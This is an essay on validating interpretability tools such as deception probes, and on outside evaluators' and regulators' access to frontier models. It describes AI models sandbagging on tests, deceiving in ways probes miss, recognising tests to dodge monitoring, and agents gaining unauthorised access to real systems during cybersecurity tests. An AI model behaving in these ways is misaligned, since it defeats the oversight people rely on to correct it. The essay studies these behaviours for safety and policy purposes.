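The arithmetic also casts doubt on the imagined system card that reported "no sign of deception". At a 1% false-alarm rate, 3,000 honest conversations should produce about 30 flags. If the company saw none, it must have used a stricter threshold, which would probably miss more deception. If it saw 30 and dismissed them, readers need to know how it decided they were false alarms.

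An investigator might instead count a model's flags. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest model would produce about 1,000 flags in 100,000 responses, and the model in the example produces 1,094. If flags on different responses are independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But an honest model with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% would produce about 1,100 flags, so the investigator would have to know this model's rate on this kind of text to within less than 0.1 percentage points.

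### A correct probe that nobody trusted

Investigators at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI had this kind of calibration problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. The other three were harmless, but the team gave some of them odd habits to confuse the investigators.

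The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, one of the sandbaggers.

Their deception probes, which followed the 2025 method, had given Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests. The investigators noticed this but did not rely on it, because they could not confirm what the probes were detecting. The odd habits also set off the probes, including in a harmless model. Another harmless model looked suspicious when the investigators compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when they used a larger set. The investigators found that the probes did not work at all on the second sandbagger when they told it to underperform and its scores did not rise.

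The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored Cedar's hidden abilities, and they identified it as a sandbagger. They finished with two correct classifications out of five. Later analysis showed that the same method would have exposed the other sandbagger, but they had run out of time to try it. The method needs access to a model's weights but no interpretability tool, and it sometimes improved harmless models too.

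This was one team investigating a few models, and the scoring rules may have encouraged them to overstate their confidence. Still, they disregarded their best evidence even though they had full access to the models and no commercial reason to ignore it. Without a measured error rate for the probes, they couldn't judge how much weight to give them.

### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

In nearly all these tests, researchers know the right answer because they planted the behaviour or instructed the model to produce it. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training might leave different traces inside the network, so a tool that finds planted behaviours may still miss natural ones.

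Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those a model acquires gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an early version of their experiment, where they trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret word dominated one model's activations so strongly that tools for examining the model's internals looked unrealistically good at finding it. They later added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related data. They expect that a secret acquired gradually could be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract.

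Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than ones a model develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to sandbag, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that developed its own strategy might write down its plan where investigators could read it, but it might also adapt to their methods and resist them.

The training can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models with planted quirks. The logit lens tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This suggests that a damaged test model can make a tool look worse than it is. But results were mixed when they planted biases about patients in medical models. Models that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less about a gender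 bias, while models that had kept more medical accuracy revealed more about a racial one. These are only correlations, and they point in different directions, so no fixed adjustment can correct a benchmark score.

A few tests don't plant anything in the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied widely used open models that give false answers about politically sensitive topics under pressure. If a model gives the true answer once the pressure is removed, that is evidence that the false answer was a lie, not a mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes detect these lies. Such tests provide better evidence about real models than tests with planted secrets do. However, they work only if the model gives the true answer under some conditions, and a well-hidden objective might never be revealed that way.

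### What each side can take from the tests

People who put validation first can point to the 2025 probes, because confidence in them soon needed qualifying. A regulator that had approved the probes on their published scores might have been using a detector that treated disobedience as dishonesty. Testing also helped fix the problem by showing researchers which examples were missing from the training data.

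People who put governance first can answer that researchers ran these tests mostly on open models. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the hidden-objectives game and the 2025 probe study both needed access to weights, activations or data that outside verifiers do not have under current rules. The sandbagging game also supports putting governance first, since even a working probe may change nothing if nobody has agreed beforehand how to respond to its alarms.

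For claims that a model has no hidden objective, the tests support putting technical validation first. The investigator in the 56-model comparison had every kind of access it could use, and even with its best tool it missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. Barez and colleagues also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the most serious failures. More access would let outsiders repeat such searches on commercial models, but it would not tell them how much the searches miss. By contrast, the latest probes seem accurate enough for choosing which responses to review, provided that someone measures their false-alarm rate on the model in question. That requires the developer's cooperation or a rule that compels it.

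## What outside reviewers can check today

Most of the tests with known answers used models that anyone can download. For a leading commercial model, outsiders can examine only what the developer or the law lets them see. With enough access, they can repeat the company's tests, or change them to see whether the results hold up.

### A claim about unknown misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic thinks it very unlikely, that is, that its staff have missed a seriously harmful tendency that affects its models' behaviour generally. Like the imagined company's "no sign of deception", this is a claim that something is absent. Anthropic gives four reasons for it.

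| Anthropic's reason | How likely the reason leaves the problem | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely | Records of how those models behaved and how staff investigated them |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely | The resulting models, or the means to train new ones |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely | Training data and records |
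| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely | The models, the test transcripts and any internal tools that staff used |

A reviewer who has only the document can still check whether its conclusion follows from its reasons. Each of the four reasons supports at most "unlikely", but the document concludes that together they make the problem "very unlikely". That inference is sound if the reasons are fairly independent. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if staff would have noticed misalignment in them. If staff relied on the same kinds of test then as they do now, a tendency that those tests miss would undermine two of the four reasons. An outsider needs the test records to find out whether staff used the same kinds of test.

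A related limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's warning that this could weaken the evidence from behavioural tests. For example, a misaligned model might underperform on a test to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also acknowledges that its measures of this awareness are imperfect.

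A tester can find the direction in a model's activations that separates obvious tests from ordinary use, and subtract it while the model takes a test. If the model then starts to misbehave, it may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, although the edit could also have damaged the model. If it still behaves well, that is only weak reassurance, as with a null result from patching.

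To repeat this experiment, an outside reviewer would need the direction, the prompts and a way to edit activations as the model runs. Repeating it would show whether the company had reported the result correctly. To learn whether the result depended on the company's choices, the reviewer would also need the freedom to try a different layer, a stronger edit or new prompts.

Anthropic's argument mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and one codenamed Model 2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2 among the company's unreleased models, so most outsiders cannot send it a prompt, let alone run these checks on it.

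### What METR has reviewed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the most experience of any outsider in checking Anthropic's risk assessments. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, then further evidence in writing and in conversation.

Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and other materials with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a separate exercise in which METR received access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This included the models' raw chains of thought,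 the unedited reasoning they write before answering. This written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report that contains the claim about unknown misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they did not repeat any experiments on the models' internals. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

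METR had access to much more information for its next review, which it published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. The data included test scores for unreleased models, according to a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. METR also interviewed Anthropic's researchers.

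In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This substantive disagreement with the company concerned the pace of research, not what any model represents or intends.

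On 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates had no report devoted to repeating or re-testing an interpretability result. For interpretability evidence, METR's published work shows that outsiders have reviewed a developer's written case, but not that they have tested the tools behind it.

### The terms of the October arrangement

Giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's could change this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to doing so on 12 September. On 15 October, Reuters reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR's November review was a separate project that began before the commitment.

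Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its outside evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrowly defined investigations | Evaluators need Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly challenge |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

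METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models (how their layers and other parts fit together). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

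Withholding the architecture from reviewers could limit their use of interpretability tools, some more than others. A linear probe needs only lists of activations and their labels, so Anthropic could let METR train and score one through internal software without revealing how the network produced those lists. Activation patching is harder to do without revealing the architecture, because the researcher has to choose which component to replace. She could work with anonymous labels such as "component 212", but she would then struggle to judge whether she had missed a backup route through the network. Free inspection of the weights would reveal much of the architecture, since the arrays show the number of layers and their widths.

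Reuters does not report whether the six evaluators are allowed to read or change activations. Access equal to a risk assessment team's might include both if that team uses interpretability tools. It might instead consist mainly of documents, transcripts and conversations with staff. Those would help METR judge how Anthropic reached a conclusion but would not let it repeat an experiment inside the network.

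### Disputes over publication

The publication terms followed a dispute. In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

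Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions. Anthropic did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports but normally redacted confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

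The companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures could protect secrets, but they could also discourage staff from speaking frankly and make it harder for one team to compare a tool's performance across companies.

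An investigation at OpenAI shows how an evaluator's dependence on a developer can affect a report even if the developer can't veto it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data.

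OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the outside reviewers' report, and the reviewers edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said the edits had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and editing decisions reflected a concern that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

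Redactions also affected METR's study of Anthropic's research. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but readers can't examine all the evidence behind its conclusion. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

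An evaluator could publish how many deceptive responses a deception probe caught and how many honest ones it flagged, without naming the layer it reads or describing the architecture. Other researchers could not repeat the test from those figures, but they could judge how much to trust the probe when it finds no deception. A list of the components that produce refusals is more sensitive because attackers could use it. Redaction rules could let a developer withhold that list without also letting it withhold the probe's error rates.

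Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms. METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but its authority still depends on an agreement with the company it examines. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot end its supervision by ending a contract.

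### What the law lets authorities demand

The EU has the strongest of the powers considered here. Article 91 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and other information needed to assess compliance. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API, which lets outside software send it prompts, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

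Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, and source code, the program that trains or runs a model, does not contain the numbers the model learned. Still, "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include running a probe or an activation-patching experiment on the developer's computers. A developer could object that a less intrusive test would be enough, and the Office would then have to explain what more the internal test could show. Someone who puts technical validation first would expect that explanation to be difficult while the tools' error rates remain unknown.

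Under Article 93, the European Commission can also require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. A developer that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

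California's SB-53 relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played in them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The law does not give any state body the power to inspect weights or test activations.

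SB-53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that hid five alarming probe results and published a clean one might break this rule, but one that honestly relied on a poor probe probably would not. The law could therefore deter some selective reporting without improving the underlying evidence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but the one-page document does not explain how to carry it out. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

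| Source of access | Documents | Activations and weights | What can follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 | Yes, on request | Probably, but the text does not name them | Required changes, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |
| California's SB-53 | Published reports and summaries sent to the state | No | Penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the law, but no power to stop a release for being unsafe |
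| METR's arrangement with Anthropic | Yes, with exceptions | Unclear, and architecture is off limits | Publication |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

These routes could complement each other. An embedded team sees daily work and may notice a problem early, but it cannot order the company to fix it. The AI Office can order changes once it has enough information to know what to ask for. If METR published evidence that a probe was failing on a particular model, the Office could use that evidence to justify demanding its own test.

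### Has outside access changed a finding?

Outside scrutiny has corrected or challenged several of developers' beliefs about their own systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes.

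Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic's staff, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, because they had to prepare material for an outsider. The original search had left out transcripts that Anthropic did not know were relevant, which is a practical reason for anyone who reports finding nothing to state what they searched.

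METR's study of research speed led to another correction. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded, after about eleven weeks with internal data, that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An outsider could not have made this estimate from released models alone, because it depended on several models that Anthropic had not released.

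METR has also run its own tests of the systems that developers use to monitor their AI agents, instead of assessing a written account. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and another spent three weeks at OpenAI working with a Redwood Research employee. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

These cases make it plausible that access would also expose mistakes in interpretability evidence, but the reviewers were checking things they already knew how to check. A reviewer can see from a transcript whether a model entered someone else's system, and can tell whether an attack got past a monitor. METR has no equally clear way to tell whether a low score from a deception probe means that the model is honest.

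METR's published work contains no comparable case for an interpretability finding on a commercial frontier model. The clearest cases come from open models. The 2025 deception probes looked highly accurate until von Klinski and colleagues showed that they also responded to prompts and obedience. The researchers could build new tests because anyone can download Llama 3.3 70B and read its activations. If the same probes had worked only on a closed commercial model, outsiders would have needed its developer's help to discover the problem.

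### The same uncertain test, run by more people

People who put technical validation first can reply that access without validated methods only lets more people run the same uncertain test. The regulator's example partly supports this. The probe flagged 80 deceptive models and 90 honest ones, so a flagged model was about as likely to be honest as deceptive, but a model that passed had only a 2.4% chance of being deceptive.

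If one in five companies with a flagged model reports a clean result anyway, another 16 deceptive models and 18 honest ones appear to pass, and the chance that a model reported as passing is deceptive rises to 4.2%. An outsider who repeats every test would expose the false reports and bring that chance back to 2.4%, but further repeats would not lower it more.

The sandbagging game gives some practical support to this reply. The investigators had full access to the models, yet they recommended deploying Cedar despite its raised probe scores. Another team with the same access and probes might well have done no better.

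The reply is much weaker if outsiders may change the test. An embedded team could measure how often a deception probe gives false alarms on a particular commercial model, where the rate may differ from that on an open model. If nearly all the conversations in a sample are honest, the share that the probe flags is a close estimate of the false-alarm rate. To measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the team would need about 38,000 independent conversations.

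The team could also plant deceptive behaviour in a copy of the model and measure how often the probe catches it. They would need permission to train the copy, and the result would apply only to planted behaviour. This test would still be more informative than repeating the company's original one, because the team would choose the behaviour and know the right answer.

METR's current terms make even the false-alarm rate difficult to measure because they bar METR from sampling customers' conversations. METR could use conversations between Anthropic's employees and the model, but those may contain more programming and fewer requests for personal advice, and a probe that responds to style could behave differently on them. Anthropic could instead run METR's code on customer conversations and share only the number of flags. That would protect customers' privacy, but METR would need to confirm which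 conversations Anthropic had included and which version of the model had produced them.

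## Whether training on a tool's output spoils it as a test

Suppose METR tested a deception probe on one of Anthropic's models and found that it caught 90% of deceptive responses. If Anthropic then trained its next model to get low scores on that probe, the 90% figure might no longer hold, even if nobody had changed the probe. Some people would conclude that a tool's accuracy depends on the rules for using it, so nobody can validate the tool first and settle the rules later. Others would treat the probe's error rate on models trained this way as one more thing to measure during validation.

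### Held-out tests and training signals

Machine-learning researchers keep some data out of training to test a model on cases it has not learned from, which is called a held-out test. An interpretability tool is a held-out test if the developer runs it on a finished model and never uses the results to change that model. It becomes a training signal if its output helps set the weights, for example if training rewards the model whenever a probe scores its answer as honest.

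A low score on a deception probe is evidence of honesty only because deceptive models usually score higher. Training that rewards low scores favours any change that lowers them. The model may become more honest, or it may keep deceiving in a way the probe does not detect. If training produces undetected deception often enough, a low score becomes weak evidence of honesty. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

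A test can also influence training indirectly. Developers often train a model, test it, adjust the training data and train again. The test score is never part of the reward, but developers keep the adjustments that improved it, so over many rounds the test becomes a training signal.

### Goodfire's proposal

In February 2026 Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed using these tools in training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, he describes current practice as expensive guessing and checking. He would rather see what a model is about to learn from each training example and choose which of those things it learns, an approach he calls "intentional design".

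His illustration is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths and also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. At each position in the text it takes the gradient *g*, which measures how small changes in the activations would affect the training objective. It multiplies *g* by a feature's direction *d* (an inner product), weights the result by the feature's activation *a*, and averages over the text:

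score = average of *a* × (*d* · *g*)

The scores show which features the text would affect most. If a user complains about the pirate talk, the developer can find the features labeled as pirate talk and leave out the changes to them. McGrath imagines a language model with a written constitution eventually making such choices for every example.

He writes that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to learn what the data implies. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that avoid opposing the data directly, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". Backprop is short for backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients.

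McGrath's main evidence concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire rewarded a model according to a probe's score, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Because training didn't change the copy, the model could raise its reward only by writing different text. McGrath reports that hallucinations fell and that the method kept working over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. He also reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which surprised him.

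This result counts against the idea that any training on a probe ruins it. But it comes from the company that developed the method, and the essay gives no detection rates before and after training. Hallucinations are also easier to study than hidden objectives, because people can check a false statement against the facts.

### The case for keeping the tools out of training

Critics have called training on an interpretability tool's output "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that penalising the unaligned thoughts a detector finds produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes this and agrees that the straightforward version of such training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models.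 He would make an exception if the tools became good enough to detect any problematic thought, which he considers unlikely.

The critics treat training on a model's internals differently from training on its outputs because it leaves no earlier stage of the model's processing to inspect. If developers train on outputs, they can still look for problems in the model's written reasoning. If they train on the reasoning as well, they can still look inside the network. Once they have also trained on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to have gone, the internals may now conceal it. A commenter who made this argument also complained that developers reverse the burden of proof by using a helpful technique until somebody shows that it damages monitoring.

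Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether Goodfire avoids the problem by choosing among labelled parts of the gradient. A commenter, JBlack, replied that this would help only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure would go into the parts they did not understand. The artificial tests of sparse autoencoders support this worry, because even the best design missed most of the rare features. A developer using such an autoencoder could remove the pirate talk but leave in a rarer lesson that no feature represents.

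Byrnes thinks a different kind of AI system might escape the problem. He argues that human compassion depends on the brain turning beliefs about other people into rewards, since a person can feel bad about a friend's suffering even when the friend is far away. He thinks this works because the rewards change a person's desires without directly changing the beliefs that trigger them. If an AI system stored beliefs and desires separately, its developers could read the beliefs, use the reading as a reward and update only the desires. Training would then put no direct pressure on the beliefs the tool reads. Current language models don't separate beliefs from desires. Byrnes corrected the argument soon after publishing it, noting that if the system happened to deceive without triggering the tool, it would still earn the reward and learn to deceive that way more often.

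### Nanda's case for doing the research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on training with model internals without endorsing its use on leading models (*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, 2026). He starts from the difficulty of specifying good behaviour. Developers may want a model to do something for the right reasons, not just because it knows someone is watching. Two models could give the same answer for different reasons, so a reward based on the answer cannot distinguish them, but a reward based on their internals might.

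He also thinks critics apply a stricter standard to internals than to everything else, since all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Whether this harms internals more than outputs is an empirical question. He doesn't accept that the test critics want to protect is reliable. He trusts no existing lie detector, and he considers the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards experimental, with no safety conclusion depending on them. The 2026 tests of deception probes support his distrust of the older detectors, though the newest ones did better.

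Nanda distinguishes several ways to use internals in training, which he expects to carry different risks:

- adding a probe's score to the training objective, so that the gradient shows the model exactly how to change the score;
- using the score as a reward, without that gradient;
- altering the model's activations while it trains, for example by removing an unwanted concept;
- doing any of these while regularly retraining the tool.

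The last worries him most. Developers who train against a frozen probe can probably build a new one afterwards, but if they keep updating the probe during training, they may end up with a model that no probe of that kind can read. He is more hopeful about steering a model between two ways of learning the same task. Training tends to take the easiest route, so an intervention only has to make the bad route harder than the good one, not withstand every possible pressure.

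His critics disagreed about which methods are safer. One guessed that using the score as a reward would do more damage than using the gradient, because the model would learn to avoid a wider range of probes. Nanda replied that reward models, which developers have long used to score answers, are often little more than a linear probe on a language model's last layer, and that interpretability still seems to work despite their use. This is a fair point, although researchers had few tools reliable enough for them to notice a decline. Neither side reported an experiment that settled the question, and Nanda said someone should run one.

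Nanda and a commenter also disagreed about how soon the issue will matter. Nanda expected leading developers to avoid these methods for now because their training systems are hard to modify. The commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take "at most a few days", and Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying to implement. If the commenter is right, technical difficulty won't give regulators much time to decide on a rule.

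### How Goodfire answered

McGrath accepts that using interpretability in training could compromise it as an independent check. In the Goodfire essay, he suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools used in training run constantly and so must use little compute, which is why he would use sparse autoencoders and similar methods for training. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use slower tools for that, such as activation oracles or AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

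He calls this solution hypothetical and wants extensive tests before anyone uses it near a frontier training run. Its main weakness, he says, is that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, so training on one tool's output could also weaken another that seems unrelated. He has more faith in activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships. But those oracles can hallucinate and give vague answers, so a developer might train with its best-understood tools and rely on a less proven one for the final test.

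In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a user of the forum LessWrong asked how much Goodfire's new $150 million in funding mattered. Another commenter replied that Goodfire's whole value proposition was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. McGrath answered that he would endorse such training in a frontier run only if someone found a strong way to separate training from testing. The commenter called this a substantial update and agreed that research on the size of the effect would be valuable.

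They still disagreed about whether to trust Goodfire with that research. McGrath thought leading AI companies were unlikely to become major customers, because there are very few of them and they could build the technology themselves. But he would not promise to refuse them, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, or a training method that had met a high standard. In its funding announcement, *Our Series B*, Goodfire seeks partners who build "high-stakes or frontier systems" and does not limit the work to monitoring. The critic also objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath replied that the agreements were no longer part of the company's default paperwork, and accepted that they gave people a reason to distrust it.

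### How retraining changes the risk

Suppose half of all training attempts produce a bad model, and a tool flags 90% of the bad models and none of the good ones. Out of 100 attempts, the tool flags 45 of the 50 bad models. The other 5 pass, along with all 50 good ones.

If a flag ends the project, 5% of projects release a bad model (0.5 × 0.1). If developers instead discard each flagged model and start again until one passes, every project eventually releases a model. Among the models that pass, there are still 5 bad ones for every 50 good ones, so 9.1% of projects release a bad model (5/55).

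Suppose developers also train every attempt against the tool, and its detection rate falls to 50%. Out of 100 attempts, 25 bad models and 50 good ones pass, so 33.3% of projects release a bad model (25/75).

| What the developer does | Projects that release a bad model | Released models that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the project after a flag | 5% | 9.1% |
| Retrains independently until a model passes | 9.1% | 9.1% |
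| Trains against the tool and retrains until a model passes | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Independent retraining doesn't make a pass less informative. A model that passes has a 9.1% chance of being bad under either of the first two rules, and only training against the tool changes that chance. Independent retraining still raises the risk per project, because projects that would have stopped now release a model.

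These figures assume that each attempt has the same independent chance of producing a bad model. Attempts often aren't independent, because a flaw in the training data can affect all of them. Suppose half of all projects have such a flaw and produce only bad models, and the tool randomly misses each bad model 10% of the time. A developer that keeps retraining will eventually produce one that the tool misses, so 50% of projects release a bad model, the same as with no tool. If the first flag ends the project, the figure is still 5%.

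The 33.3% figure also depends on bad models staying as common as before, but training against the tool is meant to make them rarer. If the tool detects 50% of bad models, the share of attempts that turn out bad would have to fall from a half to a sixth to bring the risk back to 9.1%. Out of 600 attempts, 100 would then be bad and 50 of those would pass, along with 500 good ones (50/550). Whether Goodfire's hopes or the critics' fears are borne out therefore depends on how much the training improves the models and how much it weakens the tool.

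A developer can't tell the two apart from how often the tool flags an attempt. In the third row of the table, it flags 25 of every 100 attempts, down from 45. It would also flag 25 if it still caught 90% of bad models and only about 28 attempts in 100 were bad. In that case, 3.7% of released models would be bad, rather than the 33.3% in the third row.

### Two readings of the same numbers

People who put governance first can point to the first two rows. The tool and its error rates are the same in both, but the risk per project nearly doubles because of what the developer may do after a flag. Among projects with flawed training data, the risk rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%. A study of the tool alone would not show this difference.

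People who put validation first can argue that researchers could measure the fall from 90% to 50%. Researchers could plant a behaviour in many copies of a model, train some copies against the tool, and use the known trigger to find which ones still misbehave. They could then compare the tool's detection rate on those copies with its rate on copies that had no such training. On this view, a validation study should report both rates, just as it should report whether a probe still works when the prompts change style.

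McGrath even sees training as a way to validate tools. If a tool's labels are right, training on them should change the model as intended, which gives researchers a practical measure of progress. This test works for pirate talk because anyone can see the change in the output. A developer trying to remove a hidden objective would need another way to check that it had gone, and if the only one is a second interpretability tool, that tool needs validation too.

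The validation side better explains what a detection rate is. A rate always applies to some group of models, and researchers can study the group trained against this tool. But a regulator judging a particular model has to know which group it belongs to. That depends on how the developer trained it, which the regulator can't learn from any validation study. Nanda's list suggests that results may also fail to carry over from one training method to another. So a regulator could use the 90% figure only if it had reason to believe that the developer had kept the tool out of training.

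### Reserving tools for testing

A rule that reserves certain tools for testing could provide those grounds. Suppose developers train against one tool, whose detection rate falls to 50%, but reserve a second that still catches 90% of bad models. If the tools' mistakes are independent and a model must pass both, then out of 1,000 attempts 25 bad models and 500 good ones pass, so 4.8% of released models are bad, compared with the original 9.1%. But if training against the first tool weakens the second so much that it misses exactly the same models, 33.3% of released models are bad again. Reserving a tool therefore helps only as far as the tool keeps working, and researchers would have to test that with planted behaviours before a regulator relied on it.

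A rule would also need to define training broadly, because a developer could keep a probe's score out of the reward and still use the probe to choose training examples. Staff could also see the reserved tool's results and adjust later runs until the results improved. An outside body could limit this by keeping the test private and telling the developer only whether the model passed. The developer would then learn less about how to fix a flagged model, and it could still build a similar probe because it has access to the model's activations.

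Checking compliance with a reservation rule would require training records, because a finished model's weights don't include a list of the rewards used to train it. Work on Olmo, an open model from the research institute Ai2, shows some of what such records make possible. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance, and researchers could identify individual examples because Ai2 publishes them. Checking compliance with the rule would also require the code that calculated the rewards, logs of every run including abandoned ones, and a record of who saw the reserved results.

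For a closed model, only the developer's staff have all of this by default. An embedded evaluator with employee-level access might be able to inspect it, and the EU's AI Office could request the documents. Either would find it easier to confirm that the official training code contains no reserved probe than to confirm that nobody had used the probe's results informally.

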